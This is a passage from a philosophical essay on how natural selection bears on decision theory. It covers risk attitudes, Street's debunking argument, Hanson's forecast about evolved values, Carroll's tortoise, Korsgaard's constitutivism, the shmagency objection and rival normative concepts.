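Selection can also favour choosing at random. Cooper himself, with Robert Kaplan, described animals that face snowy or clear winters with equal probability. In the extreme case, white animals survive only snowy winters and dark animals survive only clear ones. A type that always takes the same colour therefore dies out in the first winter that doesn't suit it. If each animal instead turns white with a probability of one half, about half of them survive each winter. An expected utility maximiser, by contrast, never does better by tossing a coin than by taking its best option.

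The same thing happens with the risky and safe types when all the animals have good and bad years together. In the best type, each animal independently takes the risk a quarter of the time. This type multiplies by 1.875 in good years and 1.25 in bad ones, so it grows about 70.7-fold in ten typical years, compared with 57.7-fold for the safe type.

Okasha thinks these results link evolution more closely to rivals of expected utility theory than to the theory itself. But he reports a reply by the economist Philip Curry, who proposed measuring an animal's success relative to the population average. Suppose the type that takes the risk a quarter of the time has taken over. An animal that takes the risk gets 3 ÷ 1.875 = 1.6 times the average in a good year and 0.5 ÷ 1.25 = 0.4 times the average in a bad one. An animal that plays safe gets 0.8 and 1.2 times the average. Expected relative success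 is exactly 1 either way, so an animal that maximised it would be indifferent between the two choices and could randomise. This makes selection consistent with expected utility again, but only for animals whose preferences depend on how others are doing. Okasha doubts that most organisms could keep track of that, so he finds it quite plausible that evolution tends to produce creatures that violate expected utility theory.

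There is some evidence that evolution has shaped how humans and other animals respond to risk. Okasha cites experiments in which rats violated the independence axiom in broadly the same way humans do, although he leaves open whether selection favoured those particular violations. In *Evolved Preferences* (1997), Hanson suggests that the difference between shared and independent risks may explain why people worry less about car accidents and heart attacks than about war or plague.

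The penalty for shared risk depends on how a species matures and breeds. When animals breed continuously and conditions change the population's growth rate, the population grows in the long run at the average of those rates, so a shared risk to the rate is no worse than a steady rate with the same average. Robson and Samuelson credit this result to Robatto and Szentes, whose *On the biological foundation of risk preferences* (2017) also finds that disasters still make shared risk worse. Robson and Samuelson show that the penalty can return when animals have to grow up before they can breed. A species on another planet might therefore evolve a different attitude to risk from ours just because it matured at a different age.

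### When like meets like

The philosopher Brian Skyrms showed that selection can also favour a dominated strategy if animals tend to meet others of their own type. Suppose pairs of animals play a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, now in offspring: 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for its partner. An animal leaves one more offspring by defecting, whatever its partner does.

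If half the animals cooperate and they pair up at random, cooperators average 1 offspring and defectors average 2, so cooperation dies out. But suppose 80% of each type's meetings are with its own type, as might happen if relatives live close together. Cooperators then average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 offspring and defectors average 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so cooperation spreads.

This calculation has the same form as one in EDT, because it uses the probability that an animal's partner cooperates given that the animal itself does. But it doesn't settle the dispute between EDT and CDT. A causal theorist can point out that each cooperator would have had one more offspring by defecting, just as each one-boxer would have got another $1,000 by taking both boxes. Selection depends instead on a comparison between animals that in fact act differently. This is one of the eight comparisons in *Decision Theory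 Anti-realism*, and the two sides disagree about whether it determines what an agent should do.

*Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?* treats natural selection as a filter on decision theories. In one thought experiment, a traveller is dying in the desert, and a perfect predictor will rescue her only if she would pay it one cent afterwards. Once she is safe, paying brings her no further benefit, but only people who would pay get out of the desert. The essay argues that parents went through a similar filter, since creatures that didn't look after their young left few descendants. It suggests that filters like these may be why some acts seem simply right to us.

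A commenter preferred to think that selection gave us a more or less ordinary decision theory and then adjusted what we want. On this account, the traveller pays because she hates breaking promises, and an ordinary driver would rescue her because people are bad at lying. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, so knowing which of our ancestors survived doesn't tell us which decision theory they followed.

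### Street's Darwinian dilemma

An evolutionary debunking argument aims to show that a belief loses support because selection would have produced it whether or not it was true. In 2006, the philosopher Sharon Street published an influential argument of this kind against normative realism. We can set it out in six steps.

1. Natural selection has strongly influenced what we judge to be valuable and what we count as a reason.
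2. According to realists, there are facts about values and reasons that don't depend on anyone's attitudes.
3. Either there is some relation between those facts and the influence of selection, or there is none.
4. If there is none, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if our judgements were mostly true.
5. If there is a relation, realists have to say that our ancestors survived partly because they could detect these facts. But we can explain their survival without that. Creatures that judged they had reason to feed their children left more descendants, whether or not the judgement was true.
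6. Realists must therefore accept either that our judgements are probably unreliable or that their theory relies on a poor scientific explanation.

Street concluded that we should give up the realist claim in the second step, and take values to depend on our attitudes.

We can apply her argument to the judgement that nobody should have cyclic preferences. An animal that kept leaving berries for nuts, nuts for roots and roots for berries would waste energy and go hungry. Its rivals would outbreed it, and their intelligent descendants might well find cyclic preferences absurd. This explanation involves energy and offspring but no fact about what anyone should prefer, so the descendants would find cycles just as absurd if there were no such fact.

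Debunking undermines only the belief that someone with cyclic preferences over vehicles is making a mistake even if she doesn't mind losing $15 to a dealer. It doesn't undermine the observation that the dealer can take her money, or von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, which has a proof.

The debunking argument has less force against belief in the independence axiom. Robson's results suggest that selection sometimes favours violating the axiom, so it is harder to dismiss Savage's considered belief in it as something selection would have given him anyway. If anything, the choices he later corrected are easier to dismiss this way. In Newcomb's problem, both intuitions can be given an evolutionary explanation. One-boxing may attract us because our ancestors lived among people who judged one another's characters, and two-boxing because they also handled tools and food that didn't respond to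 anyone's character. If both explanations are right, debunking gives us no reason to prefer either answer.

### Replies to the dilemma

One reply is that selection favoured these rules because they work. We trust our ancestors' beliefs about lions because the best explanation of why those beliefs were useful is that there were lions. Similarly, the best explanation of why our ancestors avoided cycles is that cycles were wasteful. If "you should avoid cycles" just means that avoiding them helps you get what you want, our ancestors could have detected that it was true. The essay on Parfitian filters quotes a similar claim by Gary Drescher, that natural selection favoured minds that correctly recognise when an act serves a goal, even when the act doesn't cause the goal to be achieved.

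This reply protects views on which normative facts are ordinary facts about what serves our aims. It doesn't help someone who believes in a "should" that goes beyond our aims, because that "should" plays no part in the explanation.

The reply also assumes that what works for a lineage works for its members. In Robson's example, selection favours animals that take 8.5 offspring when they could have had 9 at the same odds. An animal that understood its situation and cared only about its own offspring would want to override this instinct. If selection gave us a rule, that is good evidence that the rule helped our ancestors' genes to spread, but weaker evidence that it will get us what we want.

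Another reply is that debunking arguments rely on the kind of reasoning they are meant to undermine. To accept the theory of evolution, we have to weigh evidence, and our standards for weighing evidence evolved too. If an evolutionary origin undermines a standard, it also undermines the standards used in the debunking argument.

This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to debunk every normative belief, including beliefs about what to believe. Street can answer that she is showing what follows from the realists' own assumptions, so she doesn't need to share them. A more cautious debunker can target only the rules of choice and argue that they differ from rules of evidence, because bad reasoning about evidence makes bridges fall down, while a false decision theory need not produce any such signal. Admittedly, we need standards of evidence even to interpret a fallen bridge. But bridges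 could have kept falling down and mostly haven't, which is some evidence that those standards are reliable.

Realists can also try to explain why our judgements match the normative truths by assuming one such truth, that survival is usually good. Selection favours judgements that promote survival, so many of those judgements will be true, even though nobody ever detected a normative fact. This explanation is consistent, and we similarly rely on our eyes when we study whether eyesight is reliable. But creatures that saw nothing good in survival would have left few descendants, so survival would seem good to us whether or not it was.

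### Reasons beyond our own standards

Derek Parfit believed in reasons that don't depend on anything we want or would endorse. He thought the concept of a reason can't be explained in other terms, and that we grasp it through examples, such as the thought that everyone has a reason to want to avoid agony.

An anti-realist can ask what reasons independent of our standards would apply to if our intuitions about them came from something other than those reasons. For all we know, there could be such a reason to turn down every third gamble, or to keep exactly one cycle among our preferences. If somebody told us there was, most of us wouldn't know why we should care. A realist might say that we would care once we understood the reason properly. But if something counts as a reason only when we would accept it after enough thought, it is no longer independent of our standards, and anti-realists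 can look for reasons in the same way as realists do.

This objection isn't decisive, since time is also hard to define in other terms, yet we talk about it without much trouble. But clocks help to fix what we mean by "time", whereas for reasons of Parfit's kind we have little besides our intuitions. The debunking argument gives us reason to doubt those intuitions, so the two objections are stronger together. Selection may even explain why some rules seem to hold independently of us. The philosopher Michael Ruse argued that morality is effective in getting us to cooperate partly because we believe it is objective.

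Anti-realists can still look for cycles in their preferences and remove them, because they don't want to waste what they have. They can also try to hold beliefs that follow from premises they accept. But they can't fault a civilisation that is content with its cyclic preferences.

### Hanson's forecast

In *On Evolved Values*, Robin Hanson predicts that, with enough further evolution, our descendants will know that they simply value having more descendants. He calls this one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows. He writes that evolution selects creatures that behave roughly as if they had accurate beliefs and wanted many descendants relative to their rivals. Humans approximate this behaviour with a mess of habits and desires that we poorly understand. Hanson thinks a simple, abstract desire for descendants would work better in varied and changing environments, because a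 creature with that desire could work out what to do in each one.

Hanson applies the forecast to artificial descendants as well as biological ones. Even if a world government decided who could reproduce, he thinks, selection would favour creatures that were good at gaining influence over it. He sees no escape except to stop evolution or slow it drastically. That would take a strong government over the whole civilisation, and would work only until the civilisation met expanding aliens. He doesn't think it would be worth the risk of stagnation. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, is more favourable to such control. He argues that under some conditions we could preserve what we value only if a single power directed our evolution.

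Bostrom also points out that humans are far from wanting descendants in the abstract. If we did, men would donate as much sperm as they could and women would donate eggs. He thinks that if technology and society stopped changing, humans might evolve a direct desire for reproductive success. But they might instead evolve a strong aversion to birth control, or a culture of large families might spread first. He mentions the Hutterites, a religious group who oppose birth control, see high fertility as a divine blessing, and average nine children per woman. So selection can produce many descendants without producing anyone who values descendants as such. Hanson's forecast therefore depends on whether the abstract desire would outcompete cruder motives. That seems more likely if the environment keeps changing in ways that mean the cruder motives no longer lead to more descendants.

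If Hanson is right, further evolution might make our descendants more coherent than we are. Okasha objected to Curry that animals can't track how many offspring they have relative to others. Creatures who deliberately tried to increase their share of the population could keep records and work out their relative numbers. They could then treat shared and independent risks differently, as selection favours, and still maximise expected utility. But they would agree on the axioms partly because they had come to want the same kind of thing, which is a much stronger condition than any in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem.

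### Callard on motives and purposes

In *Purposes*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting, Hanson and the philosopher Agnes Callard discussed what evolution implies about our purposes. Callard agreed that we could inherit motives through evolution, but she wasn't sure we could inherit a purpose, which she takes to be the good that an action is supposed to achieve. She compared evolution to a hill. Round objects tend to roll to the bottom, but the hill isn't trying to get them there. If the rocks at the bottom were conscious, they might say that getting there had been their goal, when they had just rolled.

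Hanson accepted that evolution has no goals, but pointed out that we do, and that evolution produced us. If rocks in different places had different goals, he argued, we could use the shape of the hill to predict which rocks had which goals. He also didn't think it would help to appeal to our judgements about what is good, because if a creature pursues what it thinks is good, selection will have shaped what it thinks is good.

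Hanson is probably right that evolution can help predict what creatures will come to value. But such a prediction doesn't show whether they are right to value it, and Callard needs only this weaker point to separate purposes from motives. The same is true of rules of choice, since an explanation of why the creatures' ancestors came to avoid cycles doesn't show whether the creatures have a reason to keep avoiding them.

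Callard also thought that evolution had "a light touch", because she could do what it seems to require, having children and taking care of them, in about a quarter of her time. Hanson answered that we live in an unusually rich era and feel less pressure than our ancestors did. He said she could have had three times as many children if she had felt a strong urge to have them from a young age.

Callard suggested that we now reproduce our culture more than our genes, and that we want to do more than copy it. She was writing a book on Socrates and would be horrified if people recited it like a Bible in 200 years, because she hoped to improve on its ideas. An idea that people keep revising is harder to count than a gene, so it is harder to say what selection would favour in culture.

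Hanson thought his argument applied to culture too. Suppose a town persuades the world to wear pink and purple but gets no credit or benefit for it. The colours spread, but the habits that led the town to promote them do not, and Hanson expected such habits to die out. Callard answered that if the town cared only about the colours, it would have passed on its culture even if the town was destroyed. Hanson objected that only one piece of the culture had survived. Callard agreed, and concluded that cultures would come under pressure to pass on everything they consider significant.

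Callard found cultural explanations more unsettling than evolutionary ones. Hearing that she has certain desires because her ancestors reproduced doesn't bother her much. It would bother her more to learn that she thinks as she does only because American intellectuals all think that way, when she had supposed it was the good way to think. Decision theorists may also have more to fear from cultural explanations. The influence of their peers might explain why specialists mostly take two boxes in Newcomb's problem while readers of LessWrong mostly take one, which natural selection can't explain.

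### Whether normative truth could affect the future

Selection might also make normative truth irrelevant to what happens. Suppose some civilisations discover facts about how one should choose. The discovery will shape the distant future only if it changes what they do and they last. If following the truth slows their growth by 1% a generation relative to rivals of equal initial size, they will be about 1/23,000 of their rivals' size after 1,000 generations. If it speeds up their growth, they may do well, but rivals that grow quickly for other reasons will end up doing the same things. Either way, it seems an observer could predict the future from growth rates alone.

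This argument assumes that selection is strong everywhere, which is unlikely. A civilisation that puts all its resources into expanding has none left for internal competition. Most of its people will live behind the frontier, where selection is weaker. If the founders fix their values permanently, there may also be little variation for selection to act on. Their original beliefs could then last, including any normative truth among them. A truth can also influence people who follow it imperfectly.

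The argument is weakest where following the truth doesn't put a civilisation at a disadvantage. If a civilisation never meets a reliable predictor, its willingness to take one box or two doesn't affect how fast it grows, so it could follow whichever theory it found most convincing without being selected against. Its choice could still affect how it treated civilisations too distant to contact, since FDT may recommend cooperating with them. If cooperating barely slowed its growth, an argument about decision theory could influence what a large part of the galaxy did.

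## Whether a civilisation could accept the laws and not be bound by them

An argument about decision theory can change what a civilisation does only if the civilisation acts on arguments. Suppose the distant civilisation has proved every theorem about choice but treats none of them as advice. Its government prefers a capital by the sea to one in the mountains, one in the mountains to one on the plain, and one on the plain to one by the sea, so it keeps moving the capital. Each move costs a tenth of a year's output, and every three moves bring the capital back to where it began. The economists have pointed this out and nobody disputes it, but the government is still preparing to move again.

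### Four kinds of constraint

Saying that the laws of decision theory constrain this civilisation could mean any of four things: that ignoring them would leave it worse off, that it has a reason to follow them, that it is motivated to follow them, or that its members feel constrained by them, as people feel they have to keep a promise. To be binding, a rule only has to give them a reason to follow it.

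The four often come apart in ordinary life.

| | Ignoring the rule has a cost | There is a reason to follow it | The rule moves the person | The person feels constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient who doesn't know that his pills only work with food | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A smoker who wants a long life, knows the risks and lights another cigarette, feeling guilty | Yes | Yes | Not enough | Yes |
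| A driver who keeps to her side of the road out of habit | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A man who can't help touching wood after a boast, though he thinks it does nothing | No | No | Yes | Yes |

A cost also has to be a cost to somebody. Suppose the civilisation's people want a great telescope, and could have built it with what they have spent on moving. They have less of what they want than they could have had, and most of us would say they have a reason to stay put. An anti-realist might say only that staying put would serve their aims, and that there is no further fact about what they should do. Either way, the economists' sum doesn't motivate them and they feel no constraint, so they are like the smoker without the guilt.

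If they have no use for the extra output and never will, nobody minds losing it, and only a normative realist can hold that they should end the cycle anyway.

If accepting the laws means believing the theorems, a civilisation can accept them and carry on as before. It is harder to imagine a civilisation that judges that it *should* follow them and doesn't. People do act against their own judgement, as when a smoker thinks he should quit but keeps smoking. But if a government sincerely announced that it should stop moving, and for ten thousand years showed no inclination to stop, we might wonder what it meant by "should".

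### The comparison with evolution

Most educated people believe that natural selection shaped them, but hardly any take the theory as advice and try to leave as many descendants as they can. A couple can accept that their family will halve with each generation if every couple in it has one child, and still want only one. Perhaps the civilisation could treat decision theory in the same way, as a true account of something that isn't its goal.

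The two theories measure success differently, which weakens the comparison. Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but the couple never adopted that standard, so a smaller family isn't a loss to them. Decision theory judges their choices by their own preferences. If they most want one child and a quiet house, those outcomes get the highest utilities, and the theory recommends contraception. They would be making a mistake by their own standards if they used a method they knew didn't work instead of one they knew did, but not by having fewer descendants.

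This difference explains why ignoring decision theory is usually more foolish than ignoring the advice to breed. But it applies only to the parts of decision theory that protect what the agent wants. An agent that can't compare an egg with a wedding album need not lose anything by leaving them unranked. If a theorist told the civilisation to rank every pair of options anyway, it could reasonably refuse, just as the couple could if a biologist told them to have more children.

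Learning about evolution can also change what somebody values. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Can We Change Values?*, Hanson told Agnes Callard that he had become substantially less libertarian in the last few years. Studying how cultures spread and die out had led him to think that many familiar sets of values might fade because they don't help the cultures that hold them last. This made him care more about whether values are adaptive, and he noticed that the adaptive cultures of the past had not been very libertarian.

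When Callard asked Hanson whether he had valued adaptiveness all along, he said he had probably presumed that most of the other things he valued were adaptive, and so had never had to think about how much it mattered to him. On that account, the theory showed him a conflict between two things he already cared about, so he didn't get a goal from a description alone. Somebody who didn't care how long their values lasted could accept the same theory and remain a libertarian. Similarly, a theorem about cyclic preferences can change the behaviour of a government that wants a telescope, because the theorem shows what the moves are costing it.

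### Agents who don't value consistency

Earlier in the same conversation, Hanson had suggested we can look for mistakes in our values by checking whether they are consistent from one choice to the next. He allowed that someone might refuse the check and insist it was fine to want a blue pen today and a red one tomorrow. Callard asked whether he valued consistency. If he did, she said, he would be criticising his values from the point of view of another value, which he wasn't questioning. She gave the example of her love of buying dresses, which conflicts with her wish for space in her bedroom. Noticing the conflict doesn't tell her which to give up.

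Hanson replied that beliefs are in the same position, because we can only question one belief by relying on others. He proposed collecting many concrete cases, comparing one's choices in them, and revising one's values if the result looked too incoherent "for my taste". Callard thought this would produce only shallow changes, since people would stop when they reached what they fundamentally cared about. She said that a person might care less about "making the math of your desires work out" than about some of the desires.

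Callard seems right that consistency is one value among others, and Hanson's word "taste" somewhat supports her. But inconsistency can harm an agent that doesn't value consistency. Suppose she fills the bedroom with dresses, pays someone to take half of them away, and then pays to get them back. She has spent money and gained no space, and wanting either is enough to make her regret it. The person with the pens has lost nothing. An agent that doesn't value consistency therefore still has a reason to remove the inconsistencies that waste things it does value. Any reason to remove the harmless ones would have to come from somewhere other than its aims.

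Hanson observed that we don't rank our values against each other until a conflict forces us to, just as we hardly think about how much we value drinking water while there is plenty of it. He also pointed out that standard decision theory assumes an agent's values don't change, whereas people's values do. Callard could use the theory to see that her present desires conflict, but not to decide which of them to outgrow.

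Indifference to losses has a limit, though. If the government says it wants a telescope but calmly keeps doing things it knows will stop it from getting one, at some point we should doubt that it wants one.

### Carroll's tortoise

Suppose we try to argue the government out of moving. It agrees that it wants the telescope and that moving again will make the telescope unaffordable. It also agrees that anyone who wants something should avoid what would prevent it, but it still boards the ships.

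Lewis Carroll described the same predicament in logic in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). A tortoise accepts two premises from Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. He asks Achilles to force him to accept the conclusion (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The tortoise grants C but still doesn't accept Z, so Achilles needs (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Some months later, Achilles has written down about a thousand premises, and the tortoise expects several million more.

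Achilles' mistake is to add the rule for drawing the conclusion to the list of premises. Giving another premise to a mind that never draws conclusions from premises won't make it start. The government fails to act on the principles it accepts, much as the tortoise fails to believe what follows from the premises it accepts. The government would write another principle about means and ends in the notebook with the rest, and still not act on it.

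In *Created Already In Motion*, Yudkowsky (2008) calls the missing ingredient a dynamic, meaning something that happens inside a mind rather than something the mind believes. A mind gets from "X" and "if X then Y" to "Y" only if having the first two makes it add the third. He applies the same point to action with an invented word, "fuzzle". A mind may believe that pulling a toddler off the train tracks is fuzzle, and that there is a toddler on the tracks, but it will do nothing unless it also sends whatever it labels "fuzzle" to the part of it that controls movement. Proving to it that minds which do this are more fuzzle would help only if it was already disposed to make itself more fuzzle.

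One commenter objected that the mind would need a second dynamic to run the first, a third to run the second, and so on. The reply was that a dynamic acts directly, so nothing has to read it and obey. Another commenter's doubt is harder to answer. Every mind has to start with some dispositions, but this doesn't show that it has started with the right ones.

### Minds that no argument would move

The government may be an odd case, but for any argument, we can describe a mind that it fails to persuade. Yudkowsky argues this in *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences. A mind is a physical system, so suppose that when one mind accepts an argument, a transistor in it puts out +3 volts. We could build a nearly identical mind in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor at that moment and sets the transistor to −3 volts. No argument can be good enough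 to stop him, because "compulsion is not a property of arguments" but of the minds that process them.

Yudkowsky argues that a mind stripped of all its assumptions would be like a rock, so removing them would not leave pure reason to judge the argument. In his example of why a mind needs assumptions, two observers watch someone draw four red balls and one white one from a barrel. One observer puts the chance that the next ball is red at 5/7. The other, who started with different assumptions about the barrel, puts it at 2/7. Both updated on the evidence by the same rule of probability, so we can't say the second broke it, although most of us would bet with the first.

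There could be facts about how to choose even if some possible civilisation would reject each of them. The essay's argument applies just as well to the claims that the sky is blue and that 2 + 2 = 4, which are true even though some possible mind rejects them. If a fact had to persuade every possible mind, there would be no facts. So the stubborn government is no evidence against normative realism, though it does show that a realist can't expect every civilisation to follow normative facts just because they are true.

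We could avoid the problem by refusing to call a creature that accepts the laws but isn't bound by them a mind. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky mentions people who have tried declaring that anything that reasons differently is "by definition" not a mind, and he clearly thinks this is a cheat. A more careful argument starts from what it takes to act.

### Korsgaard on willing the means

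The philosopher Christine Korsgaard holds that following certain norms is part of being an agent, including the instrumental norm that you should take the means to your ends. *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard 2024) distinguishes willing an end from merely wanting it. To will an end is to set yourself to bring it about. The means are the available causes of that end, so in willing it you are already setting yourself to use them. Someone can want to be healthy and do nothing about it. Once she wills to be healthy and knows that she has to exercise, she has a reason to exercise, even on mornings when she doesn't want to. The advice to exercise applies only to people who will to be healthy, but the instrumental norm applies to everybody who wills anything.

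Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, explains the view through Korsgaard's comparison with a house. A builder can put up a bad house with a leaking roof, but because the purpose of a house is to provide shelter, it makes no sense for someone building one to ask why it should provide any. In Korsgaard's view, someone can likewise take the means to her ends badly and still be acting, but she can't reject the norm of taking those means and go on acting. Korsgaard makes the same claim about logic. A person who rejected a basic rule of inference altogether would have a heap of unconnected beliefs rather than a mind, so Korsgaard would presumably deny that the tortoise is a thinker at all, even one with unusual standards.

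If the government has willed to build the telescope, the demand that it stop moving comes from its own project, not from an outsider. Otherwise, it only likes the idea and has no end for the instrumental norm to apply to, so it isn't ignoring the norm.

*Against All Reason?*, by Stephen Finlay, raises a difficulty for arguments like this. A genuine norm should be one that we can reasonably expect people to meet and that people can break. Finlay argues that no version of the instrumental norm meets both conditions. If willing an end consists in taking the means to it, then a government that goes on moving never willed the telescope, and nobody can ever break the norm. If willing is something looser, such as a strong wish, the government can break the norm, but we then need an explanation of why doing so is unreasonable.

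Korsgaard would answer that an attempt to will something can fail. A person can really set out to get fit and still stay in bed, just as a builder can really build a house and get the roof wrong. That seems true to life, but there is no sharp line between a failed attempt and no attempt, and a government that has moved its capital for ten thousand years without starting to build the telescope seems not to have tried.

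Even if Korsgaard is right about the instrumental norm, that norm covers only a small part of decision theory. It requires us to take the steps we know are necessary for our ends. It doesn't settle how much risk to run, whether to satisfy the independence axiom, or whether to rank the egg against the album. It doesn't obviously settle Newcomb's problem either. Korsgaard counts causes as means, which would suit a follower of CDT, since taking only the opaque box doesn't cause the million to be there. But a follower of EDT could reply that the dispute is about what counts as a means.

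Korsgaard herself argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (2008) that nothing requires us to take the means to our ends unless some ends are themselves required. If so, decision theory can't bind us by itself, because it doesn't require any particular ends. She thinks Kant's moral law also binds us, and that it too is part of agency. Pauer-Studer objects that people who do evil often plan it with great care and seem to be well-organised agents. Whether or not this objection succeeds, Korsgaard's argument implies that decision theory binds us only if something else requires us to have certain ends.

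### Whether anyone can decline to be an agent

Suppose that following some norm is part of being an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why that would give anyone a reason to follow it. If you keep moving your knight in straight lines, you aren't playing chess, but that gives you no reason to move it properly unless you have a reason to play chess. The rules of chess can't supply that reason. Enoch imagines a creature that is very like an agent but lacks whatever aim philosophers say is essential to agency. When told that it isn't really acting, it answers that it is "perfectly happy being a shmagent". So the norms of agency would bind only those who have a reason to be agents, and the norms themselves couldn't supply that reason.

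Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, every other activity falls within agency, because playing chess, giving it up and wondering whether to take it up are all actions. Second, we can ask whether chess is worth playing without playing it, but we can't ask whether agency is worth it without exercising agency, because the question requires us to weigh reasons. A shmagent who asks for a reason is therefore already acting as an agent. A creature that truly didn't care about reasons might produce the same sounds by coincidence, but they wouldn't pose a challenge.

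People can stop being agents, for instance by falling asleep or by suicide, but someone who decides to stop for a reason is exercising agency until they do. Enoch also suggests that the shmagent could keep taking part under protest, without accepting agency's aims as its own. Ferrero answers that this makes sense for chess, where someone held at gunpoint can move the pieces and only pretend to play. But pretending is something one does on purpose, so nobody can pretend to be an agent without being one.

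Ferrero admits that this disarms a certain kind of sceptic without proving the sceptic wrong. It shows that anyone we can argue with already gives and asks for reasons, but not that doing so is worthwhile. Frege thought that being forced by our nature to accept a law of logic would not logically justify it. Similarly, being forced by our nature to be agents doesn't seem to justify agency.

*Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism* responds to this worry by arguing that the nature of agency could give agents reasons to act even if they had no reason to be agents. Parenthood plausibly works this way, since parents have reasons to feed their children whether or not they had a good reason to have them. But chess doesn't give players reasons in this way, so a defender of the argument still has to explain why agency is more like parenthood than chess.

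Ferrero's reply has another limit that matters more for decision theory. It relies on a thin idea of agency, the ability to act on reasons and to ask for and give them, and he allows that the shmagent might still be a problem for theories that require more. One such theory would count creatures as agents only if their preferences satisfied all four axioms. A civilisation with incomplete preferences could accept that its members were shmagents by this definition and still build starships, weigh reasons and point out flaws in our arguments. So even if thin agency is inescapable, many creatures could have it without satisfying the axioms.

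### Why be rational?

An agent might grant that it has to act on reasons and still ask what reason it has to be rational. What it is rational for an agent to do can differ from what the agent has reason to do. If you want a gin and tonic and believe that the petrol in your glass is gin, it may be rational to take a sip, but you have an excellent reason not to.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny argued in 2005 that there is no general reason to comply with the requirements of rationality. Suppose rationality requires us to intend whatever we believe we ought to do, and that this requirement gives us reasons. A civilisation that wrongly believed it ought to burn its libraries would then have a reason to burn them, just because it believed it should. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The usual reply is that rationality forbids only the combination of believing you ought to do something and not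 intending to do it, so the civilisation could comply by giving up the belief. Kolodny answered that not every requirement of rationality forbids only a combination.

Transitivity does seem to work like that. It forbids the government from holding all three preferences together, but the government could comply by dropping any one of them. Bootstrapping is therefore less of a problem for the axioms than for some other requirements. Kolodny's other argument, that it is unclear what reason there could be to be rational, is a bigger problem for them. If a cycle is using up money for a telescope, the telescope is the reason to end it, and we don't need to mention rationality. If the cycle uses up nothing that anyone wants, it is hard to think of a reason to end it.

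Kolodny also had an explanation of why rationality *seems* to bind us. Someone who thinks she ought to see a doctor and keeps putting it off will feel pressure to go. In his view, the pressure comes from what she takes to be reasons for going, such as the lump in her neck, and not from any rule about acting on one's beliefs. On this account, people can feel constrained even when they have no reason, as the library burners would. It also explains why the government feels no pressure, if it sees no reason to stay where it is.

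This is disputed. *Kolodny on the normativity of rationality* argues that the explanation fails and sketches a genuine role for rationality in its place. A review of Benjamin Kiesewetter's book *The Normativity of Rationality* discusses requirements that concern only how our attitudes fit together. Kiesewetter finds it unclear what calling something a requirement could mean if we may have no reason to comply with it. Someone who agrees could defend the axioms by finding a reason to comply with them. But they could as easily conclude that the completeness axiom is not a requirement for a civilisation that loses nothing by violating it.

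### Rival oughts

A normative realist may think that if it is a fact that the civilisation ought to follow a rule, then it has a reason to follow it, whatever its aims are and whatever agency involves. Eklund's *Expressivism and Alternative Normative Concepts* (2026) restates a problem for this view from an earlier book of his. Perhaps I ought to do one thing but ought* to do another, where "ought*" expresses a different but very similar concept.

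The two are alike in what Eklund calls their normative role. A review of his book, *Choosing Normative Concepts*, explains a concept's normative role as roughly what follows in a person's thinking from applying it. The role of "ought", for example, might be to settle deliberation and to support criticism of people who do otherwise. Eklund asks whether two concepts could share that role but apply to different acts.

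We can imagine this happening in Newcomb's problem. Suppose our word "ought" applies to taking one box. The other civilisation has a word, "ought*", that ends its deliberations just as "ought" ends ours, but it applies to taking both boxes. We tell its members, correctly, that they ought to take one box. They agree, and add, also correctly, that they and we ought* to take both. If we then ask which concept everyone should use, the answer may well favour ours if "should" means ought, and theirs if it means ought*. They could therefore accept every fact about what they ought to do, as they would accept a theorem, and still act on what they ought* to do.

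Realists could rule this out by claiming that a concept's role determines which acts it applies to, so that two concepts with the same role can't disagree. Eklund thinks that the most ambitious realists, whom he calls ardent realists, are committed to this claim. McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that the claim would not help secure their position, and that they can answer Eklund's challenge. A realist might hold that "ought" picks out a property that has real authority over what we do, whereas "ought*" picks out a mere imitation. That reply is coherent, and there are other concepts that fit the world better than their rivals. But the realist needs to explain what this authority is, or the other civilisation can claim that its own concept has a counterpart, authority*.

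The philosopher Justin Clarke-Doane goes further and argues that even complete knowledge of the normative facts leaves open what to do. He compares them with geometry. In Euclid's geometry there is exactly one parallel to a line through a point outside it, and in other geometries there are none or many. Once we know what holds in each, no mathematical question remains about which is right. If there are likewise many sets of normative facts, a civilisation could know that it ought to take one box and ought*, in the sense given by another set, to take two. It would have nothing more to learn but would still have to decide how many boxes to take.

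One reply is that this gap is the one Carroll found. People still have to draw conclusions from the premises they accept and make decisions in light of the facts they know. The tortoise's refusal to draw the conclusion doesn't make the sides of the triangle unequal. Similarly, if the government learns that it ought to stay put and still has to make up its mind, that doesn't show it had no reason to stay. Someone who sincerely concludes that she ought to do something, all things considered, and then asks "but what shall I do?" may lack resolve rather than information.

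This is a good reply as long as there is only one "ought". A civilisation that accepts both concepts has reached two conclusions, each of which would normally settle what to do, and more resolve won't help it choose between them. It would have to choose based on what it cares about, unless the realist can show that one concept has an authority the other lacks.
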